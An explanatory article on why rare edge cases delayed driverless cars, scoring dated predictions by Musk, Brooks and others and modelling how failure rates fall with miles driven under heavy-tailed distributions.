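# The Long Tail of Edge Cases in Driverless Cars and What It Says About Forecasting AI

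## What is the ninety-ninety rule, and what is the long tail of driving?

The ninety-ninety rule is a programmers' joke about late projects: the first 90% of the code takes 90% of the time, and the last 10% takes another 90%. The long tail of driving is the many road situations that are each rare but together too common to ignore. People who write about driverless cars often combine the two ideas. Between about 2015 and 2022, companies and commentators predicted many arrival dates for driverless cars, but the cars didn't arrive on time. A common explanation is that engineers mastered ordinary driving early, while rare situations made up most of the remaining work. Some people now expect general-purpose AI to follow the same course, working most of the time long before it works reliably.

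### From software to cars

The joke reached a wide audience in September 1985, when Jon Bentley printed it in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, an instalment of his "Programming Pearls" column in Communications of the ACM. The column collected readers' advice on computing, each piece short enough for a car bumper. This one appeared as the "Rule of Credibility" and was credited to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs. In Cargill's version, the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time, and the last 10 percent of the code takes "the other 90 percent". The times add up to 180 percent, so a team that thinks it is 90 percent done is only halfway, and the project takes 1.8 times as long as planned.

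Cargill may not have invented the line, since Bentley warned that rules were usually credited to whoever had sent them in. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists it as the *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, the name now commonly used. Its entry also includes a related law, attributed to the early British computer scientist Douglas Hartree, that the time from now until a project's completion tends to become constant.

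Another of Bentley's contributors, Marc Donner of IBM, came closer to the later argument about cars. Donner wrote that 80 percent of his programming bugs were syntax errors, 80 percent of the rest were trivial logical errors, 80 percent of what then remained were pointer errors, and the last 0.8 percent were hard. The hard bugs differ in kind from the easy ones, so a programmer's speed on the easy bugs is a poor guide to how long the hard ones will take. None of these lines is based on measurement, and Bentley told his readers to take them with a grain of salt.

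Sacha Arnoud applied a steeper version to driverless cars in early 2018, when he was director of engineering at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. In a guest lecture at MIT, *Sacha Arnoud, Director of Engineering, Waymo*, he said, "When you're 90% done, you still have 90% to go," and that 90% of the technology takes only 10% of the time. On those figures, the last 10% takes nine times as long as the first 90%, whereas in Cargill's joke the two take equally long. Arnoud also said that a team has to "10x" its size, its sensors, its testing and the capabilities of its technology. In *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'*, published in Insurance Thought Leadership, Chunka Mui summarized the lecture fairly, though not exactly, by writing that the last 10% was requiring ten times the initial effort. Taken literally, nine times the duration with ten times the staff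 would mean ninety times the labour, so Arnoud probably meant the numbers as a figure of speech drawn from experience.

Arnoud's account roughly fits the history. Google's project began in 2009. By 2010 its cars had completed ten routes of 100 miles each in Northern California, including mountain roads with cliffs, the shores of Lake Tahoe and Lombard Street in San Francisco. In November 2017, Waymo first felt confident enough to run a car with nobody in the driver's seat, in a limited area of Chandler, Arizona. The demonstration took about a year, and the first driverless trips took about seven more. But Arnoud did not say that the 2010 routes marked the 90% point, and "90% of the technology" can't be checked because it has no unit of measurement.

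### Edge cases

An edge case is a situation that a driving system may handle badly because it was rare or missing in the system's training and testing, whether or not a human would find it strange. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for some 30 years, argues for a definition like this in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Even common conditions such as rain are edge cases for a car that learned to drive only on sunny days. A human driver would easily recognize a child in a yellow raincoat, but Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

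Sometimes an edge case is a new combination of ordinary things. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go, but if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the bottom of the pole is fixed. At a school crossing, a guard's stop paddle is a signal to stop when it is held out but not when it hangs at the guard's side, and a student may have a stop sign printed on a backpack.

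Arnoud's examples came from Waymo's driving. One of its cars encountered a human figure, perhaps a mannequin, lying in the bed of a moving pickup truck. A system that classified the figure as a pedestrian and yielded to it would brake hard at 35 miles per hour and risk being hit from behind. In another case, the side of a bus reflected a passing car, so a simple detector would count two cars. On a freeway, an overhead sign can reflect off the rear window of the vehicle in front and appear to the car's laser sensors as an object on the road ahead.

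People face such situations too, and mostly cope. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin for him to see. If he had driven between them, his car would have caught the leash.

### The long tail

A distribution has a long tail, or heavy tail, when many kinds of event are each rare but together too frequent to ignore. Suppose there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation and each occurred once in ten million miles. A car would meet one every thousand miles on average, and it would nearly always be a kind the car had not met before.

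Koopman compares learning about such events to studying a lottery by looking at tickets. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets has roughly one chance in 300 of containing a winner. Someone who knew the lottery only from that sample would probably conclude that nobody ever wins the grand prize. Severe crashes are also too rare to appear in most samples, even though they are the outcome that matters most.

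A large fleet meets rare events more often than any one driver does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) refers to "one in a million events" that its cars deal with every week. Arnoud equated four million miles with about 300 years of one person's driving, so a million miles is about 75 years. If Waymo's phrase means once in a million miles, its fleet meets every week what a human driver might meet once in a lifetime. Waymo also concedes that it's impossible to find every edge case on the road, and it uses simulation to look for more.

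Koopman complains that companies use "edge case" as an excuse after an embarrassing incident, as if rare meant harmless. But he also holds that any mistake by a driving system, equipment defects aside, is by definition an encounter with an edge case. If he is right, "edge cases caused the delay" is true of any delay caused by driving errors, and it explains very little unless someone shows that the situations were both rare and numerous.

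### Levels of automation and operating domains

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, provides the usual terms for describing who is driving. It defines six levels. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, while the driver supervises and handles whatever the system misses. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is on. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system isn't restricted to certain places, weather or times of day, though it could still pull over to wait out a white-out snowstorm. The levels describe the role a manufacturer designed a system to fill and don't measure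 how well it drives.

Systems at Levels 1 to 4 have an operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which they may work. The domain can matter more than the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car for mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A company can also shorten the tail by shrinking the domain, since a car that stays parked when it snows meets no edge cases involving snow. A date for "driverless cars" therefore means little unless the forecaster says where they will drive. SAE International points out that companies may also limit the domain for reasons of revenue or risk management, so a small domain does not prove that the technology is weak.

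A disengagement occurs when, during testing, the safety driver in the car takes over or the system hands back control. Starting in 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report disengagements. These reports are not designed for comparing companies, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The department's new rules of April 28, 2026 abolished the reports. Companies must now report system failures, total miles, cars that get stuck in a live traffic lane and, during testing, sudden braking, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

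A car without a safety driver may still have human help. In remote assistance, a person outside the car provides information or suggests a path when the car's software can't decide what to do. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The car still does all the driving and remains at Level 4. But Koopman regards today's robotaxis as hybrids of computer and human, because people supply the judgement in situations that are new to the computer.

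### Nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when success rises from 99% to 99.9%. In *The March of Nines*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly gives the example of household electricity. A home with 99.9% reliable power goes without it for about one working day a year, and a home with 99.99% reliable power for about an hour. Kelly took the phrase "march of nines" from high-tech industry, and Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla, has made it common in discussions of driverless cars.

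Human drivers set a high standard on this scale. Kelly estimates that they have about one injury collision per million miles and one death per 100 million miles, which is six nines per mile for avoiding injury collisions and eight for avoiding deaths. The number of nines depends on the unit, so the same drivers have seven nines for avoiding a fatal crash when measured per ten-mile trip. A claim that a system "has three nines" is therefore incomplete without knowing what counts as a failure and over how much driving or work it is measured.

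Kelly reports workplace folklore that each additional nine of reliability costs as much as the one before, and a claim by some technologists that in certain cases each costs ten times as much. If every nine costs the same, going from three nines to six doubles a project's total bill. If each costs ten times the last, the bill grows about a thousandfold. Kelly offers no data for either claim. He expects Waymo to need at least another decade and another $25 billion, about what it has spent so far, before one person can look after 100,000 cars. Equal cost per nine gives that result only if Waymo still needs as many nines as it has already achieved, and Kelly states neither number.

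### Three separate claims

Arguments about the long tail usually run together three claims that could be true or false independently.

One is about roads: rare situations are collectively frequent. Koopman and Waymo agree on this, although they disagree about how well driverless services cope.

Another claim is that each further nine takes as much engineering work as the last, or more. This does not follow from how often rare situations occur. Arnoud told a questioner at MIT that Waymo wanted its systems to learn general principles of safe driving that would carry over to new situations, and that it had never aimed to compile a library of events and encode a response to each. To the extent that this works, a single improvement removes thousands of rare failures at once, and the next nine may take little work even though the tail is long. Koopman is doubtful. He observes that retraining a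 system on an edge case sometimes fails to correct the behaviour, and he suspects that systems which learn the whole driving task in one piece are especially hard to correct.

The remaining claim is that forecasters fail to allow for any of this. That may be false even if each extra nine of reliability is hard to achieve, since a forecaster can allow for a long final stretch and still miss the date because money ran out or a regulator intervened. Knowing the rule doesn't prevent the mistake either. In the lecture where he warned of the second 90%, Arnoud also said that Waymo was looking for a product launch "pretty quickly".

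The following sections test each claim separately because each needs its own evidence. Incidents from driverless fleets are evidence about how often rare situations occur, and the fall in failure rates over time is evidence about how much effort each additional nine of reliability takes. The test of the claim about forecasters begins with the dates they gave.

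## What was predicted for driverless cars, and how far off were the dates?

In 2020, the public could ride in a car with nobody at the wheel in one part of metropolitan Phoenix. By the end of 2026, they could do so in about a dozen American cities, but no company had a car that could drive itself everywhere. A forecast of "driverless cars by 2020" was therefore right if it meant service in one area, six years too early if it meant service in about a dozen cities, and still unfulfilled if it meant cars that could drive themselves everywhere. Most of the well-known forecasters were wrong because they promised something close to the last of these.

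### Three meanings of "driverless"

In the weakest useful sense, driverless cars have arrived when some members of the public can ride somewhere with no human driver in the car. Waymo began carrying passengers this way in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in 2019, and opened the service to the public in 2020. Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM), followed in San Francisco in 2022. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who worked at MIT and has founded several robot companies, took three Cruise rides in one evening. Brooks (2023) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Cruise had about 32 cars, which ran from about 10:30 at night to 5 in the morning in good weather. They avoided congested streets and took about twice as long as a human driver would.

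A stronger meaning is a service in many cities, say ten. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) counts five US cities where Waymo operated at the end of 2025. *Robotaxis* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026), a news agency report from December 2026, puts Waymo in about a dozen US cities, with more than 500,000 rides a week.

In the strictest sense, a driverless car can go wherever a person could drive, with no human help. That is roughly Level 5 on SAE International's scale, and Brooks observed in January 2026 that nobody yet claimed to have it.

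The same bare promise scores very differently under the three meanings:

| Meaning | First true | Promised by 2018 | Promised by 2020 | Promised by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rides with no driver, in part of one city | 2020 | 2 years late | On time | 1 year early |
| A service in ten or more US cities | 2026 | 8 years late | 6 years late | 5 years late |
| Any road, no human help | Not by December 2026 | Unmet after 8 years | Unmet after 6 years | Unmet after 5 years |

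Expectations about who would own the cars also changed. According to Brooks, people first imagined a self-driving car as a family car that its owners would tell where to go. They now mostly mean a taxi. Waymo's success with taxis doesn't make a 2016 forecast about family cars correct, although a lenient judge might still count it.

### Seventeen dated predictions

The statements below by Travis Kalanick, Mark Fields, Carlos Ghosn, Volvo and Henrik Christensen come from a history of the field that Quartz published in 2019. Those by Wang Jin, Business Insider, Honda and McKinsey come from a 2021 retrospective in Gizmodo Australia. John Zimmer's come from his essay *Lyft Co-Founder*, and Chris Urmson's come from Brooks's post *AGI Has Been Delayed* and its comments. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, made his forecasts in interviews, at investor events and on social media. "Missed" means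 that the claim, as worded, was false on its due date.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | What was true by then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalanick, Uber, 2014 | The change would take decades: "I'll see you in the year 2035" | 2035 | About a dozen US cities with a service by December 2026 | Open |
| Urmson, Google, about 2015 | So many driverless cars that his son would not need a licence | 2020 | Public rides in part of one metropolitan area | Missed |
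| Wang, Baidu, 2015 | Baidu selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers | 2020 | No such car on sale from Baidu | Missed |
| Fields, Ford, 2015 by Quartz's dating | A Ford with no pedals or steering wheel that drives itself in a predefined area | 2021 | No such Ford in service | Missed |
| Musk, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | December 2017 | Teslas needed a supervising driver | Missed |
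| Musk, January 2016 | Owners can summon a car from across the country, and it charges itself on the way | January 2018 | Not possible | Missed |
| Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | September 2021 | Human drivers provided most rides | Missed |
| Ghosn, Renault-Nissan, 2016 | An autonomous car for city conditions | 2020 | Carmakers' systems still needed a driver in cities | Missed |
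| Volvo, 2016 | Its own self-driving model | 2021 | Volvo had pushed the date back by 2019 | Missed |
| Business Insider, 2016 | Debut of cars that handle every road situation with no help from the driver | 2019 | No such car | Missed |
| Cruise, before its delay of 2019 | A commercial driverless ride service | 2019 | Cruise postponed it without a new date | Missed |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Level 4 vehicles probably appear, at first in limited areas | 2022 | Waymo and Cruise ran them in limited areas | Met |
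| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | On sale in March 2021 | Missed by three months |
| Christensen, UC San Diego, 2017 | Driverless cars are "10, 15 years out" | 2027 to 2032 | Not yet due | Open |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | None | Missed |
| Urmson, Aurora, April 2019 | Small-scale deployments within five years | April 2024 | Several small services | Met |
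| Musk, April 2022 | Tesla's cameras and software match or exceed human drivers | End of 2022 | Teslas still needed a supervising driver | Missed |

Thirteen of the seventeen forecasts missed their dates, one by only three months. The two that came true were for small services in limited areas.

Some of the failed predictions nearly came true, but at a different company. By 2021 the public could ride in a Level 4 vehicle with a restricted operating domain, as Fields had predicted for Ford, but it belonged to Waymo and had a steering wheel. Ford had begun to retreat by 2019, when its next chief executive, Jim Hackett, said, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," according to Quartz. Brooks reports that Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo, their joint self-driving company, in 2022 after spending $3.6 billion. Cruise launched its service about three years late, and it was far smaller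 than a normal taxi fleet.

Zimmer's forecast is harder to defend because it included a quantity. He expected autonomous cars to provide "the majority of Lyft rides across the country" within five years, which was false in 2021 under any definition of "autonomous". The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025* pointed out at the time that his dates were much earlier than the car industry's. When Lyft went public in 2019, three years after Zimmer's forecast, it moved the target to 2029 in its filing, doubling the estimated wait from five years to ten.

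Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project and later ran the start-up Aurora, told interviewers in 2019 that driverless cars would spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as evidence that even insiders now thought the problem was very hard. A reader objected in the comments, quoting other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments, and also "tens of thousands" of vehicles, within five years. Brooks replied that the longer forecast referred to Level 5 and the shorter one to restricted services. Urmson could therefore have been sincere in both, and critics and admirers could each quote the one that suited them. The small deployments arrived on time, but even in May 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, had only 1,500 cars.

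Ghosn's full statement is also hard to judge. He gave 2020 for the autonomous car in cities and "probably 2025 for the driverless car". The second date looks good if a Waymo taxi counts, but too early if he meant a car that Renault or Nissan would sell.

### Musk's receding date

Musk made enough forecasts to show how far away he thought the goal was in each year. The table lists one broad claim per year from 2015, with the number of calendar months from the statement to the last month in which it could have come true.

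| Statement | What a Tesla would do | Last month allowed | Months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Drive with complete autonomy | December 2017 | 24 |
| June 2016 | Drive with complete autonomy | June 2018 | 24 |
| May 2017 | Let its driver sleep | May 2019 | 24 |
| March 2018 | Drive itself in all modes of driving | December 2019 | 21 |
| February 2019 | Go door to door without an intervention | December 2019 | 10 |
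| July 2020 | Have the basic functions of Level 5 | December 2020 | 5 |
| January 2021 | Drive more reliably than a human | December 2021 | 11 |
| April 2022 | See and drive as well as a human, or better | December 2022 | 8 |
| May 2023 | Drive with full autonomy | December 2023 | 7 |
| October 2024 | Drive unsupervised in Texas and California | December 2025 | 14 |
| April 2025 | Let its owner sleep, in many US cities | December 2025 | 8 |
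| December 2026 | Drive unsupervised everywhere on Earth | December 2027 | 12 |

Musk's estimates of the time remaining got shorter at first and then stopped shrinking. Until early 2018, he put the goal about two years away. From 2019 on, his statements in the table put it about nine months away on average, though his robotaxi forecast of April 2019 allowed 20 months. If his December 2015 forecast had been right, the time remaining would have reached zero at the end of 2017. Instead, his estimate went from 24 months to 12 in eleven years.

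The roughly constant interval since 2019 fits Hartree's law, and GM's announcements fit it over a much longer period. Drawing on Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) reports that GM promised at the 1939 World's Fair that autonomous vehicles would arrive by 1960, and promised in 2010, with a Chinese partner, that they would arrive by 2030. The promises were 71 years apart, and each put the goal about 20 years away.

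Musk's goal also changed in scope, so the intervals are not strictly comparable. The cleanest comparison uses his test of whether a person could fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination. In October 2014 he predicted this for 2023, about nine years away. In 2017 he said it was two years away, and in April 2025 eight months away, but only in "many cities in the US". In July 2025 he hoped to offer rides to half the US population by the end of that year. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* compares that claim with his cross-country promise of 2016. After narrowing the claim for two years, he widened it again in December 2026, when he told shareholders that he was 99% confident of unsupervised driving "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

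His stated confidence has been a poor guide to whether his predictions would come true. In February 2019 he was "certain" of door-to-door driving within the year, adding, "That is not a question mark." In January 2021 he was "highly confident" of beating human reliability within the year. Neither happened. He has sometimes been more candid, admitting in July 2023 that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again.

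Musk understood the problem of rare failures when he gave the two-year estimate in 2017, but the estimate was still much too early. He explained at the time that the real difficulty was making a car work more than 99.9% of the time, because nobody should sleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand.

Many of Musk's forecasts are also hard to score because he separates what the software can do from what regulators will allow. In 2016 he expected regulators to need at least a year after the technology worked. In 2020 he called their approval "the big unknown", and in 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung, he again said availability depended on them. The distinction is reasonable because each country sets its own rules, but outsiders can't check his claims about the software's ability until Tesla removes the supervising driver.

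Musk has done better with narrow, near-term predictions. In June 2025 he said that a Tesla would first drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on June 28, and Tesla completed the 15-mile delivery on schedule. He also promised paid, unsupervised rides in Austin that June. The rides began on time, on June 22, but a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat, so it is doubtful that they counted as unsupervised. For his most famous demonstration, he promised that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without a single touch, even for charging. A reader quoted by CleanTechnica believed that a Tesla had made a coast-to-coast trip about nine years after the promise, with people plugging in the charger.

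### The cautious forecasters

Gill Pratt, who ran the Toyota Research Institute, was more cautious. Quartz reports that he said in 2017 that the industry was "not even close" to Level 5. He was right, but he gave no date, so his accuracy can't be measured in years. It is too early to judge two longer-range projections from the same source. IHS Markit expected sales of 21 million highly or fully autonomous vehicles in 2035, and the engineers' association IEEE expected three in four vehicles to be fully autonomous by 2040.

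McKinsey's 2017 forecast was better than either kind because it was specific and could be tested soon. McKinsey expected Level 4 vehicles within five years, but only for particular uses and places. It also warned that validation might take years because the systems had to encounter many uncommon situations, according to Gizmodo Australia. The forecast allowed for the long tail and came true, which weakens any claim that forecasters in general overlooked rare situations, though one example can't show how many allowed for them.

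Brooks made the most thorough set of cautious forecasts, a list of dated predictions that he published on January 1, 2018 and promised to score every year until 2050. Most of his predictions about driving say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. The right-hand column below gives the results if cars with remote assistance count as driverless, as they do under SAE International's definitions.

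| Prediction of January 2018 | No earlier than | Brooks's own verdict | Verdict if remote assistance is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct | Narrowly wrong, if Waymo's Phoenix-area service of 2020 counts |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Correct | Correct: Waymo passed ten cities in 2026 |
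| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, called early in mid-2026 | Very probably correct |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, in part of a major US city | 2032 | Not conceded | About eight years too late |
| Driverless taxis on all streets in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Open | Open |

The first and fourth rows depend on what Brooks meant by "driverless". In the 2022 scorecard, Brooks refused to count Waymo's Arizona service because staff watched the cars from a control centre, rescue vehicles sometimes brought out a human driver, and the service gave very few rides. He said that in 2018 the term had meant that no person was involved, even from a company office. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a San Francisco service that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for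 2032. He still didn't count it, because remote staff helped the cars and because Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about pick-up and drop-off points.

There is a good case for his reading, because executives had promised cars that would need no people, and a taxi company that employs remote staff hasn't saved all the labour it promised to save. But Brooks himself had used a looser test in 2019, when he predicted that there would be no autonomous Tesla taxis at the end of 2020. He set three conditions: no human safety driver, members of the public who choose the destination and pay, and ordinary streets with human-driven traffic. He was right about Tesla, but Waymo's public service of 2020 appears to meet all three conditions, since none of them rules out remote help.

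By mid-2026 Brooks had agreed, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, to count services with remote help towards his fifty-city forecast, "since the world has changed out from under me". That forecast still holds easily, because Waymo would have to go from about a dozen cities to fifty during 2027 to prove it wrong. He did not apply the looser rule to the 2032 forecast, which would fail under it.

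On the looser rule, then, Brooks was off by about a year on the first service and the first ten cities, and by about eight years on free choice of destination. That is much better than Musk or Zimmer. But his "no earlier than" wording helped him, because such a forecast fails only if the event comes early and counts as a success if the event never happens. Brooks himself asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting that dedicated freeway lanes for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021 and self-parking garages no earlier than 2023. Both predictions held because hardly anyone was working on either idea.

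### Which predictions people remember

Seventeen predictions drawn largely from retrospectives can't give a failure rate for the field, because retrospectives rarely cover modest forecasts that came true. Gizmodo Australia, for example, was looking for embarrassing predictions and treated Honda as an exception.

Brooks tracked a list of predictions that was fixed before the results were known, which partly guards against hindsight. He copied it in 2017 from a website that collected predictions by industry leaders. By January 2022, 17 of the 23 predictions had come due, and Brooks judged that none had happened. By January 2026 he counted 20 predictions, 18 of them due, and again judged that none had happened, even late. Hindsight can't explain a score of zero, but that score depends on his strict reading of the predictions. The website also gathered public announcements by executives, who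 are not a random sample of informed people.

Quartz noted that by 2019 few companies would still give a date for full self-driving, but Musk kept giving dates. Most of the missed dates in the early 2020s were therefore his, and counting each one separately means counting essentially the same forecast repeatedly.

Companies had other reasons besides prediction for the dates they gave. Zimmer's essay promoted a network of autonomous cars that Lyft was planning with General Motors. Kalanick's remark about 2035 was more accurate, but he was reassuring Uber drivers who feared for their jobs, so he had a reason to choose a distant date. In 2018 Urmson was describing what customers wanted when he said Aurora's partners "would like to see a 2020 or 2021 kind of time frame". In September 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla investors over Musk's timelines, accepting the company's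 argument that his statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. The incentive for optimism remains large, since Ehsan estimates that self-driving supports much of Tesla's market value of $1.68 trillion.

People with no cars to sell made similar mistakes, so salesmanship can't explain all of the errors. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley wrote in 2013 or 2014 that cars might be fully autonomous as early as 2018 and that the technology would spread to the whole market by 2026. Business Insider expected ten million self-driving cars by 2020, some of them only partly autonomous.

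Opinion then became more pessimistic. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, Business Insider suggested that total autonomy might be decades away. In 2022 Bloomberg complained that the industry had spent $100 billion and was going nowhere, which Brooks cited as a sign that others had come to share his view. Four years later the strictest forecasts were still unmet, but "going nowhere" had also proved a poor forecast, since Waymo was operating in about a dozen cities.

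## Why do rare situations come to dominate the remaining work?

Musk knew about rare failures when he gave his two-year estimate in 2017, and McKinsey allowed for them in its forecast of the same year. But a forecaster can't estimate the delay just from knowing that rare situations exist, because the delay depends largely on how many kinds there are. A company can find and fix a hundred kinds one by one, but if there are a hundred thousand, it can fix several hundred and still have a car that fails almost as often as before.

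### Two cars with the same failure rate

*Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018), compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The companies developing the cars each test for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

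The first car meets each kind of surprise about ten times, so its engineers have plenty of chances to fix all 100. The chance that at least one kind never appears is about 1 in 220. The second car meets only about 1% of its kinds of surprise. Its engineers fix nearly 1,000 problems, ten times as many as the first team. Their car now travels 1.01 million miles between surprises, up from 1 million.

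At the start of testing, no one could have distinguished the two cars by failure rate alone. The incident logs would have been more useful, because the first car's surprises soon begin to repeat, while the second car's are nearly always new.

Koopman calls this problem the heavy-tail ceiling. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, also from 2018, warns that a heavy tail of surprises could make acceptable safety unattainable by drive-fail-fix, which means driving the car until it fails and then fixing that failure. The ceiling is more economic than mathematical, because the second car would eventually reach a tenth of its original failure rate, but only after about 230 billion miles. Koopman estimates that one billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly argues that, with a heavy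 tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any company can afford.

### How the failure rate falls with miles

A short formula covers both cars and everything in between. Suppose that situations of kind i occur at random, on average λᵢ times per mile, and that engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time it occurs. The probability that kind i has not yet occurred after T miles is exp(−λᵢT). If it has occurred, it causes no more failures. If it hasn't, it still causes λᵢ failures per mile. Multiplying the two and adding up over all kinds gives the expected residual failure rate:

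R(T) = Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢT)

For Koopman's second car, this is 100,000 × 10⁻¹¹ × exp(−0.01), or 0.99 failures per million miles, which matches his figure.

Probability theorists study the same sum as a problem about throwing balls into boxes, where an empty box corresponds to a situation the car has not yet met. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys the case where the number of boxes is unlimited. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives almost the same expression for a very simple learning program that memorizes the answer to every question it has seen and fails on every new one. A car fails in the same way if its engineers fix only the exact situations it has met.

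If all kinds of situation are equally common, as they are for each of Koopman's cars, the failure rate falls exponentially with miles driven. Each tenfold reduction then takes the same number of extra miles, 230 million for the first car and 230 billion for the second. Real situations vary enormously in frequency. Testing removes the common ones early, so the remaining failures come from increasingly rare kinds. Hutter shows that after n examples, most of the error comes from kinds with a frequency near 1 in n, because more common kinds have already appeared and much rarer ones contribute little.

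To see how quickly the rate falls, suppose that the number of kinds with a rate near λ is proportional to λ^(−1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means a heavier tail. At α = 0.5, there are about three times as many kinds at each tenfold step down in frequency, so each step contributes about a third as many failures as the one before. With so many kinds, an integral can replace the sum:

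R(T) ∝ ∫ λ × λ^(−1−α) × exp(−λT) dλ

Substituting u = λT moves T outside the integral and leaves

R(T) ∝ T^(−(1−α))

The company must therefore multiply its total miles by 10^(1/(1−α)) to gain a nine, which is a factor of 100 at α = 0.5 and a factor of about 10 when α is near 0. At α = 0.5, about 84% of the remaining failures come from kinds that occur less than once in T miles, so most of them are of kinds too rare for the company to expect to have seen.

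Hutter derives the same law from a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of each kind falls as a power of its rank, roughly as word frequencies do in text. At α = 0.5, the hundredth most common kind would be 10,000 times rarer than the most common. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) concludes more generally that the same learner improves exponentially when situations are equally common and by a power law when they follow a Zipf distribution.

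The tenfold case is close to the best that drive-fail-fix can do if new kinds never run out. Hutter found that the error falls only as 1/n even when frequencies drop exponentially with rank, which makes the tail very thin. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that the usual assumption about the tail no longer determines a formula when α = 0. If the number of kinds is finite, the decline eventually becomes exponential, but as the second car shows, this may take hundreds of billions of miles.

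Under the same assumptions, the number of kinds that a fleet has met grows as T^α. At α = 0.5, a fleet that drives a hundred times as many miles meets ten times as many kinds, and each nine needs ten times as many repairs as the last. When α is near 0, each nine needs about the same number. If each repair costs about the same, α near 0 matches one rule that Kelly heard from engineers, that each nine costs as much as the one before, and α = 0.5 matches the other, that each nine costs ten times as much, so both rules could be accurate for systems with different tails.

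### From miles to years

A company that drives the same distance every year takes longer to gain each additional nine of reliability. If α is near 0 and the company reaches some level of reliability after one year, it gains the next nine in year 10 and the one after that in year 100. If α is 0.5, it doesn't gain the next nine until year 100.

A growing fleet does much better. If cumulative miles grow by a factor g each year, each nine takes

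ln 10 / ((1−α) ln g) years

which stays the same from one nine to the next. The table gives the results for several tails.

| α | Total miles needed for the next nine | Repairs compared with the last nine | Years per nine if total miles double yearly | Years per nine if total miles triple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10 times | About the same | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 22 times | 2.2 times | 4.4 | 2.8 |
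| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 13.3 | 8.4 |

Adding nines at a steady rate therefore requires exponential growth in miles driven. Someone who watches a fleet gain a nine every four years can reasonably expect another in the next four only if the fleet can keep tripling its total miles each year. At α = 0.5, three more nines require a million times the miles, so a company that starts with a million miles would need a trillion. It would have to find another way to learn about rare situations long before it reached that total.

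None of these authors gives a measured α for driving. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

### Estimating the tail from an incident log

Good-Turing estimation lets a company estimate its current residual failure rate without knowing the shape of the tail. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have missed.

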